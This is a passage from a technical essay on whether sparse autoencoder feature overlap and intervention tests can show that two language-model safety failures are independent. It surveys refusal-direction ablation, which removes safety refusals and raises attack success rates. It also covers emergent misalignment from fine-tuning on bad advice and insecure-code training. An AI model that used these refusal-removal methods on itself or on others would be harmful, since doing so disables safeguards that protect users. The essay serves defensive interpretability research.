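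Their first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE now includes it twice. The highest cosine similarity between the new feature's decoder vector and any in the smaller dictionary largely predicted the result. In GPT-2, features for which this value was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction.

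Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One unmatched feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Retraining alone does not explain so many unmatched features, because 94% of features had a close match when two dictionaries were the same size.

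Small dictionaries are incomplete, so two failures could share something that the dictionary has no feature for. A small dictionary can also make two failures look more alike than they are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an effect called hedging, in which a small dictionary merges features that tend to occur together. Two failures that each use a different one of the merged features would then appear to share a feature.

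The features of large dictionaries can often be broken down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features, to express each vector as a sum of about four simpler ones from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. When given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked out the feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries often combine what small dictionaries list separately.

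Training results can't settle which size to use either. In the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, reconstruction error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so by that measure the largest is always best. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a more extreme example using artificial data, where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features scores better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best two-feature dictionary.

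Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose whichever suits the task. That is sensible for a task with a measurable goal, such as steering a model. A comparison of two failures has no such goal, and choosing the size that separates them most clearly would assume the conclusion. Reporting the overlap at every available size is better.

Some evidence suggests that the problem has limits. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained SAEs of increasing size on small networks with 64 hidden neurons. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the number of features leveled off as the dictionaries grew, but with a very weak penalty it kept rising. The paper argues that comparisons between networks remain valid if the SAEs have the same settings. But these networks had learned only three simple tasks, which limited how many meaningful features there could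 be. Using the same settings also doesn't solve the problem for overlap, since the blue square and blue circle share a dictionary in both cases, yet their overlap is 1/3 in one and 0 in the other.

Bolik and colleagues provide better evidence that overlap reflects something about the model. They compared everyday words by the Jaccard overlap of their active features and by the cosine similarity of the model's raw activations, and the two tended to rise and fall together. So the strongest form of this view, that overlap depends only on the dictionary, is wrong. However, overlap was no better than cosine similarity at sorting words into human categories such as birds, and often slightly worse, so in that experiment the features added little to a comparison that needs no SAE.

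### What Matryoshka SAEs change

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to reduce splitting and absorption. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct activations with its whole dictionary. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the SAE also had to reconstruct them using only the first 2,048 features, then only the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If a general feature among the first 2,048 stopped firing on "Lily" because a later, more specific feature covered it, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct "Lily" badly. Training penalizes that error, so the general feature keeps firing.

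With about 40 features active per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

A large part of splitting and absorption therefore comes from how researchers train SAEs. This is a reason to distrust low overlaps from ordinary dictionaries, but it also suggests that better dictionaries could give more reliable overlaps. Matryoshka training doesn't remove every source of instability, though. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective switched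 off many of a noun's features in Matryoshka SAEs too, and concluded that absorption was probably not the main reason.

If a Matryoshka SAE works as intended, different behaviors should overlap more among its early, general features than among its later ones. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested this on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as the models scored news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. These are not safety failures, but the method of comparison is the same. Only the Gemma 3 dictionary came from Matryoshka training.

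The researchers divided each dictionary into five equal parts by feature number and calculated the Jaccard overlap between criteria within each part. For the features active in Gemma, the average overlap was highest in the first part and lowest in the second. In Qwen, it generally rose toward the end of the dictionary. The overlap between the same criteria therefore varied with the part of the dictionary, and the pattern differed between the two models.

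This is only weak evidence about Matryoshka training. With five parts, neither trend was statistically significant, and the parts may not match the levels of Gemma's nested dictionary, whose boundaries are not public. Haldar and colleagues say they can't identify the cause of the difference. Among the features that tracked expert ratings, the highest overlap between two criteria was 0.28 in Qwen and 0.56 in Gemma. They don't conclude from this that Qwen separates the criteria better, because the dictionaries also differ in size and sparsity.

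Their comparison of dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 features, near the end of Gemma, is more encouraging. The number of features that tracked the ratings barely changed for most criteria, going from 74 to 68 for coherence and from 87 to 83 for consistency. Large-scale splitting would normally have increased these numbers. But similar counts don't guarantee similar overlaps, because different features could be tracking the ratings in each dictionary.

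### How a shared direction can disappear from the count

Suppose a small dictionary has a general "harmful request" feature with decoder vector g, and that this is the only feature that failures A and B share. In a larger dictionary it splits into eight narrow features with decoder vectors

d_i = √0.7 g + √0.3 p_i

Here p_i is the private part of feature i. The private parts and g all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so each d_i also has length 1, and the cosine between any two of them is 0.7. If failure A activates features 1 to 4 and failure B activates features 5 to 8, the number of shared features falls from one to zero.

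Yet one intervention, removing g from the model's activations, still affects all eight. It leaves only √0.3 p_i of each decoder vector, reducing the vector's length from 1 to 0.55. If the model uses g to produce both failures, both should weaken.

A developer could find a similar intervention without studying B. The average of A's four decoder vectors has a cosine of 0.95 with g, and removing that average direction shortens each of B's decoder vectors to a length of 0.61. Holding A's four features at zero would do nothing to B, as expected from the zero overlap, but another defense fitted to A could still transfer.

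### Comparing clusters and spans

Supporters of feature comparisons can reply that the shared direction is still visible in the decoder vectors, and that researchers miss it only if they count identical features. They could instead compare clusters of similar features or the spans of the two sets.

To compare clusters, a researcher links features whose decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above a threshold, then counts the clusters involved in both failures. Leask and colleagues used such links to replace groups of features in a small dictionary with their counterparts in a larger one. The replacements improved reconstruction on average, but most of them made it worse, so the groups were only roughly equivalent.

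The result depends on the threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 0.69 puts all eight features in one cluster, which both failures use, while 0.71 keeps the features separate and leaves no overlap between the failures. There is no standard value, and Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma. A low threshold can also link unrelated features through a chain of intermediate ones.

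Comparing spans avoids the threshold. The span of a feature set contains every direction formed by adding multiples of its decoder vectors. The comparison finds the pair of directions, one from each span, with the highest cosine, then repeats this among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen. In the example, the cosines are 0.90, 0, 0 and 0, which correctly indicates one largely shared direction and three that are not shared.

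However, larger feature sets have more similar spans even when the sets are unrelated. For two random sets of 100 vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space, the closest pair of directions, one from each span, has a cosine of about 0.31. With 500 vectors in each set, the cosine is about 0.65. Real features are not random, so a researcher would also need to compare each failure's features with those of unrelated behaviors in the same SAE.

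Both methods are better at detecting splitting than absorption. The split features in the example each keep a large part of the general direction, but feature 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with "starts with S". Neither threshold that Leask and colleagues used would link it to that direction. Its contribution was large only because it fired so strongly, and comparing decoder vectors doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires.

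Weighting each decoder vector by the feature's change in activation would account for this. But summing the weighted vectors for all features only gives the SAE's reconstruction of the difference in means. The comparison would then need no SAE, and it would no longer separate the cause of a failure from what merely accompanies it.

Failures can also be compared by using a meta-SAE to find the simpler parts that their features share. But a meta-SAE is also a dictionary whose size someone has to choose, and the one that Leask and colleagues trained explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Some of the parts it found are also incidental. The Einstein feature's parts included one for words starting with a capital E, and the parts of a feature for the Android operating system included one for Californian cities. Two failures could share parts like these without sharing a mechanism.

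## The view that only interventions can show independence

On a third view, comparisons made while a model runs normally, such as counting shared features or comparing spans, cannot show that two failures are independent, because independence concerns what happens when part of the model changes. Two failures might have entirely different features at one layer, but removing the features of one might still weaken the other a few layers later. The only way to test independence is therefore to intervene on one failure and measure both.

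Much of the evidence comes from research on refusal, because a model whose refusal is removed complies with harmful requests, which is a safety failure. Earlier work found that ablating a single direction, the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts, was enough to make many models comply. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating this direction raises the attack success rate from 2.5% to 78.6%.

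Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that control refusal. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones without changing its answers to harmless ones. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose combinations, with no negative weights, also controlled refusal. Two researchers studying the same behavior could therefore find directions that are perpendicular to each other.

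### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Within a single layer, perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other. Let v and r be directions of length 1 and x an activation. Ablating v gives

x̃ = x − (v · x) v

and the amount of r in the result is

r · x̃ = r · x − (v · x)(r · v)

If the directions are perpendicular, r · v = 0 and the last term vanishes, so the amount of r stays the same.

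The next layer takes the activation x as input and adds its output f(x), so the amount of r becomes r · x + r · f(x). Ablating v doesn't change the first term, but it can change the second by changing the input to f. For example, suppose f adds max(0, v · x + r · x − 1) units of r. If the activation contains one unit of each direction, the layer adds one unit of r, for a total of two. With v ablated, the layer adds none, and the total is one.

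A linear layer could also couple the directions, but the effect would always be proportional to the amount of v removed. With a nonlinear layer, the effect can also depend on the rest of the input. If the activation in the example had contained one unit of v and no r, the layer would have added nothing with or without the ablation, so a test on such inputs would miss the connection.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of coupling in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ran 128 harmful instructions through the model. At every layer, they measured the cosine between each direction and the last token's activation, with and without ablating the other direction. Ablating either direction weakened the other's expression in later layers.

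Some later studies of refusal therefore use ablation as well as the angles between directions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself. Their directions are 75° apart, which the paper takes to show only that they are distinct. Its evidence that they have separate roles is that ablating SAE features aligned with one direction selectively reduced the corresponding kind of refusal.

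*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the directions for refusing harmful requests and for mistakenly refusing harmless ones partly overlap. Ablating the general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. It also removed some mistaken refusals, but fewer than correct ones.

### Representational independence

Because perpendicularity had failed as a test, Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter condition. Two directions v and r are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

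cos(x_l, r) = cos(x_l without v, r)

cos(x_l, v) = cos(x_l without r, v)

Here "x_l without v" is the activation at layer l after ablating v at that layer and all earlier ones. Checking every layer catches indirect effects that a comparison at one layer would miss.

Real directions can meet this condition only approximately. Even within one layer, ablating v shortens the activation, which slightly raises the absolute value of the activation's cosine with r. If v accounts for 4% of the activation's squared length, that value grows by about 2%.

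To find independent directions, they added to their search a penalty on changes in these cosines. They found a refusal direction that was nearly independent of the difference in means, then several more, each also independent of those already found. Ablating any one of them made models comply with harmful requests significantly more often than ablating a random direction did, although the directions found later had weaker effects.

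They then ablated several of these directions at once in Gemma 2 2B. The attack success rate rose with each added direction, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers did not produce a similar gain. They call the effects additive and conclude that the directions capture different aspects of refusal. The gains shrank after the fourth direction, so the effects are only loosely additive.

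The study therefore undermines perpendicularity as a test, but it shows that researchers can find directions that barely affect each other. This second result is limited because the researchers enforced independence with a penalty that covered only harmful instructions and the first 90% of layers. Applying the penalty closer to the output constrained the model too much. Results varied so much between runs that the researchers trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best. They optimized all the directions toward the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

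More importantly, all these directions control one behavior. A failure can have several mechanisms, so two failures aren't necessarily independent just because a direction from one is independent of a direction from the other. If failure A depends on directions 1 and 2, and failure B on directions 2 and 3, then directions 1 and 3 could pass the test even though the failures share direction 2.

### Angles depend on the choice of coordinates

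Another objection concerns the angles themselves. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training doesn't determine the angles between directions at the model's output. There, the model takes the product of its final activation λ with a vector γ_y for each possible next word y, and computes

P(y) ∝ exp(λ · γ_y)

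For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ_y with Aγ_y and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves all the products unchanged. The probabilities therefore stay the same, but the angles generally change.

Suppose two words have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final activation is (2, 3). The activation's dot products with the word vectors are 2 and 3. If A leaves the first vector unchanged and moves the second to (1, 1), the activation becomes (2, 1). The dot products are still 2 and 3, but the angle between the word vectors changes from 90° to 45°. No test of the model's output could determine which angle is right.

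Park and colleagues suggest choosing the measure of angle by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as a word's language can vary without changing whether it refers to a man or a woman. A causal inner product is a way of multiplying vectors under which all such pairs are perpendicular. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is unrelated to the value of the other. One solution is then

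⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary.

They tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as two languages, often were not. Steering with the formula was also selective. For example, the direction from male to female made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but did not make "King" more likely relative to "king".

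A causal inner product makes separable concepts perpendicular by definition, so using its angles to test for independence would be circular. The assumptions also allow a family of such products, and the researchers had no principle for choosing among them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, argues that the same near-perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it should not.

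Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues defend ordinary angles in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). They agree that the training objective doesn't determine these angles, but argue that gradient descent tends to make unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular anyway. In their simulations, however, concepts usually came out nearly perpendicular whether or not they were statistically related, so a right angle is weak evidence of independence even if ordinary angles are meaningful.

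The objection is strongest at the output, and Park and colleagues don't address the intermediate layers, where researchers usually apply SAEs. In those layers, the model's normalization steps depend on ordinary lengths, so an arbitrary change of coordinates would change the model. But switching from angles to feature counts doesn't avoid the issue entirely, because SAE training minimizes ordinary squared distance, and a different measure of distance could produce different features.

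### Features that accompany a failure without carrying it

Interventions can also show that removing the listed features doesn't stop the failure. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a model on insecure code labelled with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning.

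To explain why the warnings had so little effect, Enkhbayar compared SAE features. Feature 8684, which is associated with code execution, activated at 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model represents warning about insecure code and writing it in the same way. This reverses the usual inference by going from high overlap to a common mechanism.

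Clamping four of the identified features to zero while the model was running left the rate of insecure code at 88%. When Enkhbayar instead fine-tuned the model with the identified features clamped, the rate fell to 0%. The paper's explanation is that the behavior is spread over many features, so others compensate when a few are missing.

The first result would also make sense if the four features merely accompanied insecure code. The success of clamping during training counts against that, but showing that the choice of features mattered would require a run that clamped randomly chosen features. Feature 8684, the main evidence of overlap, was not among the four. The link between behavior and features is also weak, because the rates for the different kinds of training data come from Llama-3.2-3B and the features come from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The experiment does show that a feature can pass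 a statistical check for its association with a behavior and still be a poor target for a defense.

### Features that stay silent until others are gone

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, offer more direct evidence of redundancy. They looked for SAE features whose ablation makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. They started with features aligned with the refusal direction and discarded those with little effect, leaving 110 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B-IT.

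Many of these features (77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts where they were supposed to matter, yet leaving them out made the ablation much less effective. In Llama, compliance fell from about 70% of 861 prompts to 43%, and in Gemma from 33% to 12%. When the researchers ablated only the active features, many of the inactive ones became active. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features made Llama comply on no prompts and Gemma on five, so general damage doesn't explain the effect.

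A top-k set based on normal activations would leave out such backup features. If safety failures have similar backups, two failures could share no active features and still rely on the same inactive ones. A defense that clamps only the active features might also fail because the backups take over.

Prakash and colleagues then used a statistical model of how features interact to find a second group of features, none of which was in the first. In Llama, ablating only the second group also worked on 330 of the 372 prompts where ablating the first group's active features had worked. It also switched off an average of 12% of the first group's active features and reduced the activation of the rest by 81%. The two groups had no features in common, but they affected the same behavior and one strongly influenced the other.

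Some of this influence may run from earlier layers to later ones. Each layer has its own SAE, so features in different layers always count as distinct, even if the later one only passes on the earlier one's signal. In Gemma, ablating the second group worked on only 8 prompts and did not reduce the activation of the first group's remaining features. The researchers take this to mean that refusal in Gemma is more diffuse, with several paths to the same result.

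### Rerouting during training

Backups can also develop during training. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one domain makes a model misbehave in others. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training on bad financial advice and listed the features that had changed most. They kept 20 that, when used for steering, could make the original model misbehave and the misaligned model behave better.

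They then repeated the training with a penalty on these features. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty is

max(0, z_i − z_i,base)²

where z_i is its activation in the model being trained and z_i,base its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature above its original level. For features that misalignment weakens, the sign is reversed.

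A strong penalty cut misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalized one gave a similar reduction with almost no loss of coherence. Blocking the same 20 features also worked when the bad advice concerned other subjects. Across six domains, it cut misalignment by an average of 93%, and the models still learned the narrow task almost as well. Penalizing random features, or features chosen only for their change in activation, worked less well or not at all. Steering tests were therefore a better way to choose which features to penalize than the usual ranking by change in activation.

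When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The features might have changed their meaning, later layers might have learned to work around the block, or the model might have started using other features at or before the blocked layer.

There was little sign that the features had changed meaning, since the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, though good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature kept its meaning. Misalignment also returned when the later layers were frozen, so changes in those layers were not necessary for its return. Replacing the activations at the blocked layer with the original model's as each word of the answer was produced eliminated the misalignment, so the signal had to be present at that layer. Repeating the search found new features that could control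 misalignment, and blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower during long training.

The third explanation fits best, and it complicates any inference from overlap. Early and late misalignment are the same failure on the same test questions, but the features that control it have partly changed. As with the backdoors, low overlap between the early and late features would be a reason to refit the defense, and refitting it to include the new features did help.

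### What can go wrong with an intervention

Supporters of feature comparisons can reply that interventions are also hard to interpret. An ablation may put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, so a change in the second failure could result from damage rather than a shared mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe a way to measure how far an intervention goes. They paired true statements with false ones that were otherwise identical and looked at neurons whose activation differed within a pair. If the activation is a on the statement under test and a′ on its partner, setting it to v amounts to a dose of

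dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero, a common form of ablation, is a dose of −2, well past the false statement's value. For a pair with activations of 1 and −1, setting it to zero is a dose of 0. The same ablation can therefore remove a signal on one prompt and more than reverse it on another.

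Interventions can also hide a real effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how removing one attention layer makes another increase its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a component's direct contribution with the change in output when that component is removed. If a component adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

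Ahmad and colleagues argue that this compensation doesn't come from spare parts that switch on. In their account, some components already push against the main signal in the normal model, and this opposition shrinks when the signal does. The contribution of such a component is roughly

contribution = own + γ × dose

with a negative γ. If its own contribution is 1 and γ is −2, it contributes −1 in the normal model and +1 when the signal is gone. Removing the signal then seems to recruit a helper, though the component has followed the same rule throughout. This pattern, or its counterpart with a positive γ, held for 68 of the 81 downstream components they examined in four models. It also held for seven of the ten attention heads they could test on a different task in GPT-2 Small. They confirmed it only for doses between −1 and 1, and setting a feature to zero can go beyond that range, so it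 may not explain the silent refusal features.

A null result from ablation is ambiguous. If ablating the features of failure A leaves failure B unchanged, B may not depend on those features, or something else may have compensated for their loss. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, is an example. Steering with its two directions changed the model's judgments, but ablating them had almost no selective effect, which the paper attributes to redundancy.

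The same paper also tests independence by checking whether the order of two interventions matters. Its two directions had an order effect of 0.719, compared with an average of 0.915 for random pairs. The paper calls the difference highly significant, but about 8% of the random pairs scored as low or lower, so the result could easily be chance. Directions with weak effects would also pass this test, because swapping the order of two weak interventions makes little difference.

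A test of representational independence is less vulnerable to hidden compensation, because it measures the other direction at every layer rather than only the output. If ablating v weakens r and a later component compensates, the output may not change, but the activations' cosine with r will have fallen in the layers between. The test would still miss compensation that runs entirely along a third direction.

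## How much overlap chance alone would produce

Many comparisons of two failures report only a count of shared features or a cosine similarity, because interventions take more work. Interpreting either number requires two reference points. The chance level is the overlap between unrelated feature sets, and the same-failure ceiling is the overlap between two independent measurements of one failure. A low overlap suggests separate mechanisms only if it is well below the ceiling, which can itself be low.

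### Cosines between random directions

Suppose two directions of length 1 point at random in a space of d dimensions. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so rotate it until the first direction is (1, 0, ..., 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, which must be 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution, in which the probability density of a cosine c is proportional to

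(1 − c²)^((d − 3)/2)

In high dimensions this is almost a normal distribution.

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero, and only about one random pair in 700 is that far away. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems, uses three standard deviations as its threshold for significance. By that standard, two nearly perpendicular directions can still be related.

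Searching for a match raises the bar. The probability that a random cosine exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), which reaches 1/m at t = √(2 ln m). The best match for a direction among m random ones therefore has a cosine near

√(2 ln m / d)

For d = 4,096, the approximation gives a best match of about 0.07 when m = 32,768 and 0.076 when m = 131,072. These values are slightly high, and typical best matches are closer to 0.065 and 0.070. The largest cosine rises when every direction is compared with every other. By a formula that Cai and colleagues derive, it is about 0.10 among all pairs of 32,768 random directions. They also calculate that chance can produce a much larger cosine in few dimensions, as high as 0.615 among 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions.

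The ten "misaligned persona" features found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had cosines of 0.079 to 0.134 with the difference in means. These values are small, but they are probably not due to chance. If the dictionary's 131,072 decoder vectors were random, the 200 best matches would have cosines of about 0.046 to 0.070. All ten features exceed that range, though the lowest does so only slightly.

All of this assumes that no direction is more likely than another. *Axis Tour* (2024), a paper on word embeddings, derives the 1/d variance on the condition that no single coordinate dominates the product of the two vectors. Real activations vary much more along some axes than others. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, spread equally among them, the standard deviation of a random cosine would be 1/√100 = 0.1, and a cosine of 0.05 would be unremarkable. More generally, an effective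 dimension replaces d:

effective dimension = (λ₁ + ... + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + ... + λ_d²)

Here the λ's are the variances of the activations along their principal axes. Researchers can estimate them from the same activations that produced the directions, so there is little reason to use the raw dimension instead.

### Shared features in top-k sets

For feature counts, suppose that each failure's list contains k features drawn at random from a dictionary of m. Each feature on the second list has a probability of k/m of also being on the first, so the expected number of shared features is k²/m. Putting this number into the formula for Jaccard overlap gives approximately

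(k/m) / (2 − k/m)

| List length k | Dictionary size m | Expected shared features | Probability of sharing none | Expected Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16,384 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.0031 |
| 100 | 32,768 | 0.31 | 74% | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 131,072 | 0.08 | 93% | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 131,072 | 7.6 | 0.05% | 0.0038 |

With lists of 100 features, the most likely result for two unrelated behaviors is no shared features. Finding none therefore doesn't show that two failures have less in common than unrelated behaviors do. For chance to produce an empty overlap less than 5% of the time, k²/m must be at least about 3, where k is the list length and m is the dictionary size. That requires lists of about 222 features from a dictionary of 16,384, or 627 from a dictionary of 131,072. Larger dictionaries reduce the expected overlap, and feature splitting reduces it further.

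Small positive counts are much more informative. With 100 features from 16,384, two random lists share three or more only about 2% of the time. An index from research on gene selection makes the asymmetry visible. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) uses a measure by Kuncheva that subtracts the chance level from both the observed number of shared features, s, and the largest possible number:

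(s − k²/m) / (k − k²/m)

Identical lists score 1, and the overlap expected by chance scores 0. The 12 shared features that Tiwari and colleagues found between their two rankings score 0.11. Lists from the same dictionary with no shared features would score −0.006, so scores can fall only slightly below chance.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, found an overlap far above chance. They mapped the activations of five language models into one shared space and trained a single SAE on it, with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. When two models had read the same text, their active sets had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.6, which corresponds to sharing about 24 of the 32 features. Random sets of that size would share 0.03 features on average. Chance overlap is not always negligible, though. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety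 Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compare lists of 128 out of 1,024 model components, for which the same formula gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.07.

### Why uniform chance is the wrong comparison

The formula k²/m treats every feature as equally likely to enter a list. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how often an SAE selected each of its features over a million tokens, and found a rarely used majority, about 75% of the dictionary, and a heavily used minority. If feature i has a probability p_i of entering either list, the expected number of shared features is

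p₁² + p₂² + ... + p_m²

For lists of a given length, this sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so unequal use of features increases the overlap expected by chance. Suppose that half of every 100-feature list comes from 400 common features in a dictionary of 16,384, and the other half comes from the remaining 15,984. Two lists would then share on average 50²/400 + 50²/15,984, or about 6.4 features, by chance. That is about ten times the figure when all features are equally likely.

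Six shared features would be far more than the 0.61 expected under the uniform chance level, but close to the 6.4 expected under the realistic one. Under the realistic level, an empty overlap would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so it can be informative in a way it can't be under the uniform level. The researcher would still have to rule out a selection step that removes common features from one of the lists.

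Some features are active more often than others, and how much this affects chance overlap depends on how features are scored. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examined four tasks that a model performs by following examples in its prompt. Depending on the task and the type of SAE, between 4 and 78 features were active on at least 90% of the examples. A list of the features most active during a failure will include features like these, whatever the failure is. A score that contrasts two sets of examples removes them if they are equally active in both.

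Cosines between activation profiles are especially vulnerable, because activations are never negative and so the products in the formula cannot cancel. Take two features that are simply on or off, independently of each other, and are on for fractions p and q of the inputs. The cosine between their profiles is

pq / √(pq) = √(pq)

If two unrelated features are each on for 90% of inputs, the cosine between their activations is 0.9, and if each is on for 1%, it is 0.01. Subtracting each feature's average activation before computing the cosine gives the ordinary correlation, which is 0 in both cases.

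The prompts can also create overlap. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that individual tokens or short stretches of context explained the vast majority of the features it selected as possible reasoning features. Three ranking methods largely agreed on the top 100 features, but this did not show that the features captured reasoning. If a researcher writes the prompts for two failures from the same template, features for the template's wording may enter both lists. Using different templates can make one failure look like two.

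### Better baselines

One remedy is to randomly shuffle the "failure" and "no failure" labels within each contrast, repeat the entire selection, and count the shared features, perhaps a thousand times. The shuffled lists come from the same dictionary, prompts and scoring rule, so features that vary a lot are still more likely to be selected. The proportion of shuffles with at least the observed overlap measures how surprising that overlap is. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the wording of the prompts, so two failures can exceed the shuffled level just because their prompts differ from the controls in the same superficial way.

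A shuffle tests only the effect of what it changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image models, matched features from one SAE with features from another and tested whether ablating them had corresponding effects on the output. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. When the study paired the same features at random, none of 4,608 pairs passed. That rules out random matching as an explanation. As the paper points out, it doesn't isolate any effect of how the SAEs learned their decoder vectors, because the control changed only the matching.

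Another remedy is to compare features with random ones that fire equally often. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a new type of SAE whose decoder vectors have many entries fixed at zero. It calls a feature novel if the tokens on which it fires have a Jaccard overlap below 0.1 with those of every feature in ordinary SAEs. In one version of the new SAE, 60% of the features were novel. When the study replaced each feature's tokens with a random set of the same size, 100% were novel, so the real features matched far better than chance. Two ordinary SAEs that differed only in their seed also failed to match on 68% of features, so the new SAE was about as similar to an ordinary one as a second ordinary one would be.

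A researcher could match frequencies in a top-k comparison by replacing each feature on one failure's list with a random feature that fires about as often on the same prompts, then recounting the overlap. This controls for some features firing more often than others, but not for shared wording or subject matter.

The most complete baseline is the overlap between pairs of unrelated, harmless behaviors, such as answering in French and writing numbered lists. The researcher builds a list of features for each behavior, using the same SAE, score, list length and style of prompt as for the failures. Features that respond to almost any change in the model's behavior then raise the baseline as well as the overlap between the failures. Twenty behaviors give 190 pairs, enough to see whether the failures' overlap is unusual, although pairs that share a behavior are not independent evidence. Choosing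 unrelated behaviors still requires judgment.

Such a baseline is probably far above k²/m. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* selected features for several ways of altering a prompt, and the sets for different alterations had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.354, or 0.316 with a second selection method. Both figures are probably higher because each alteration used the same prompts. Even so, researchers who found an overlap of 0.3 between two failures and compared it only with the uniform level could mistake a general response to changed prompts for a common mechanism.

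### The same-failure ceiling

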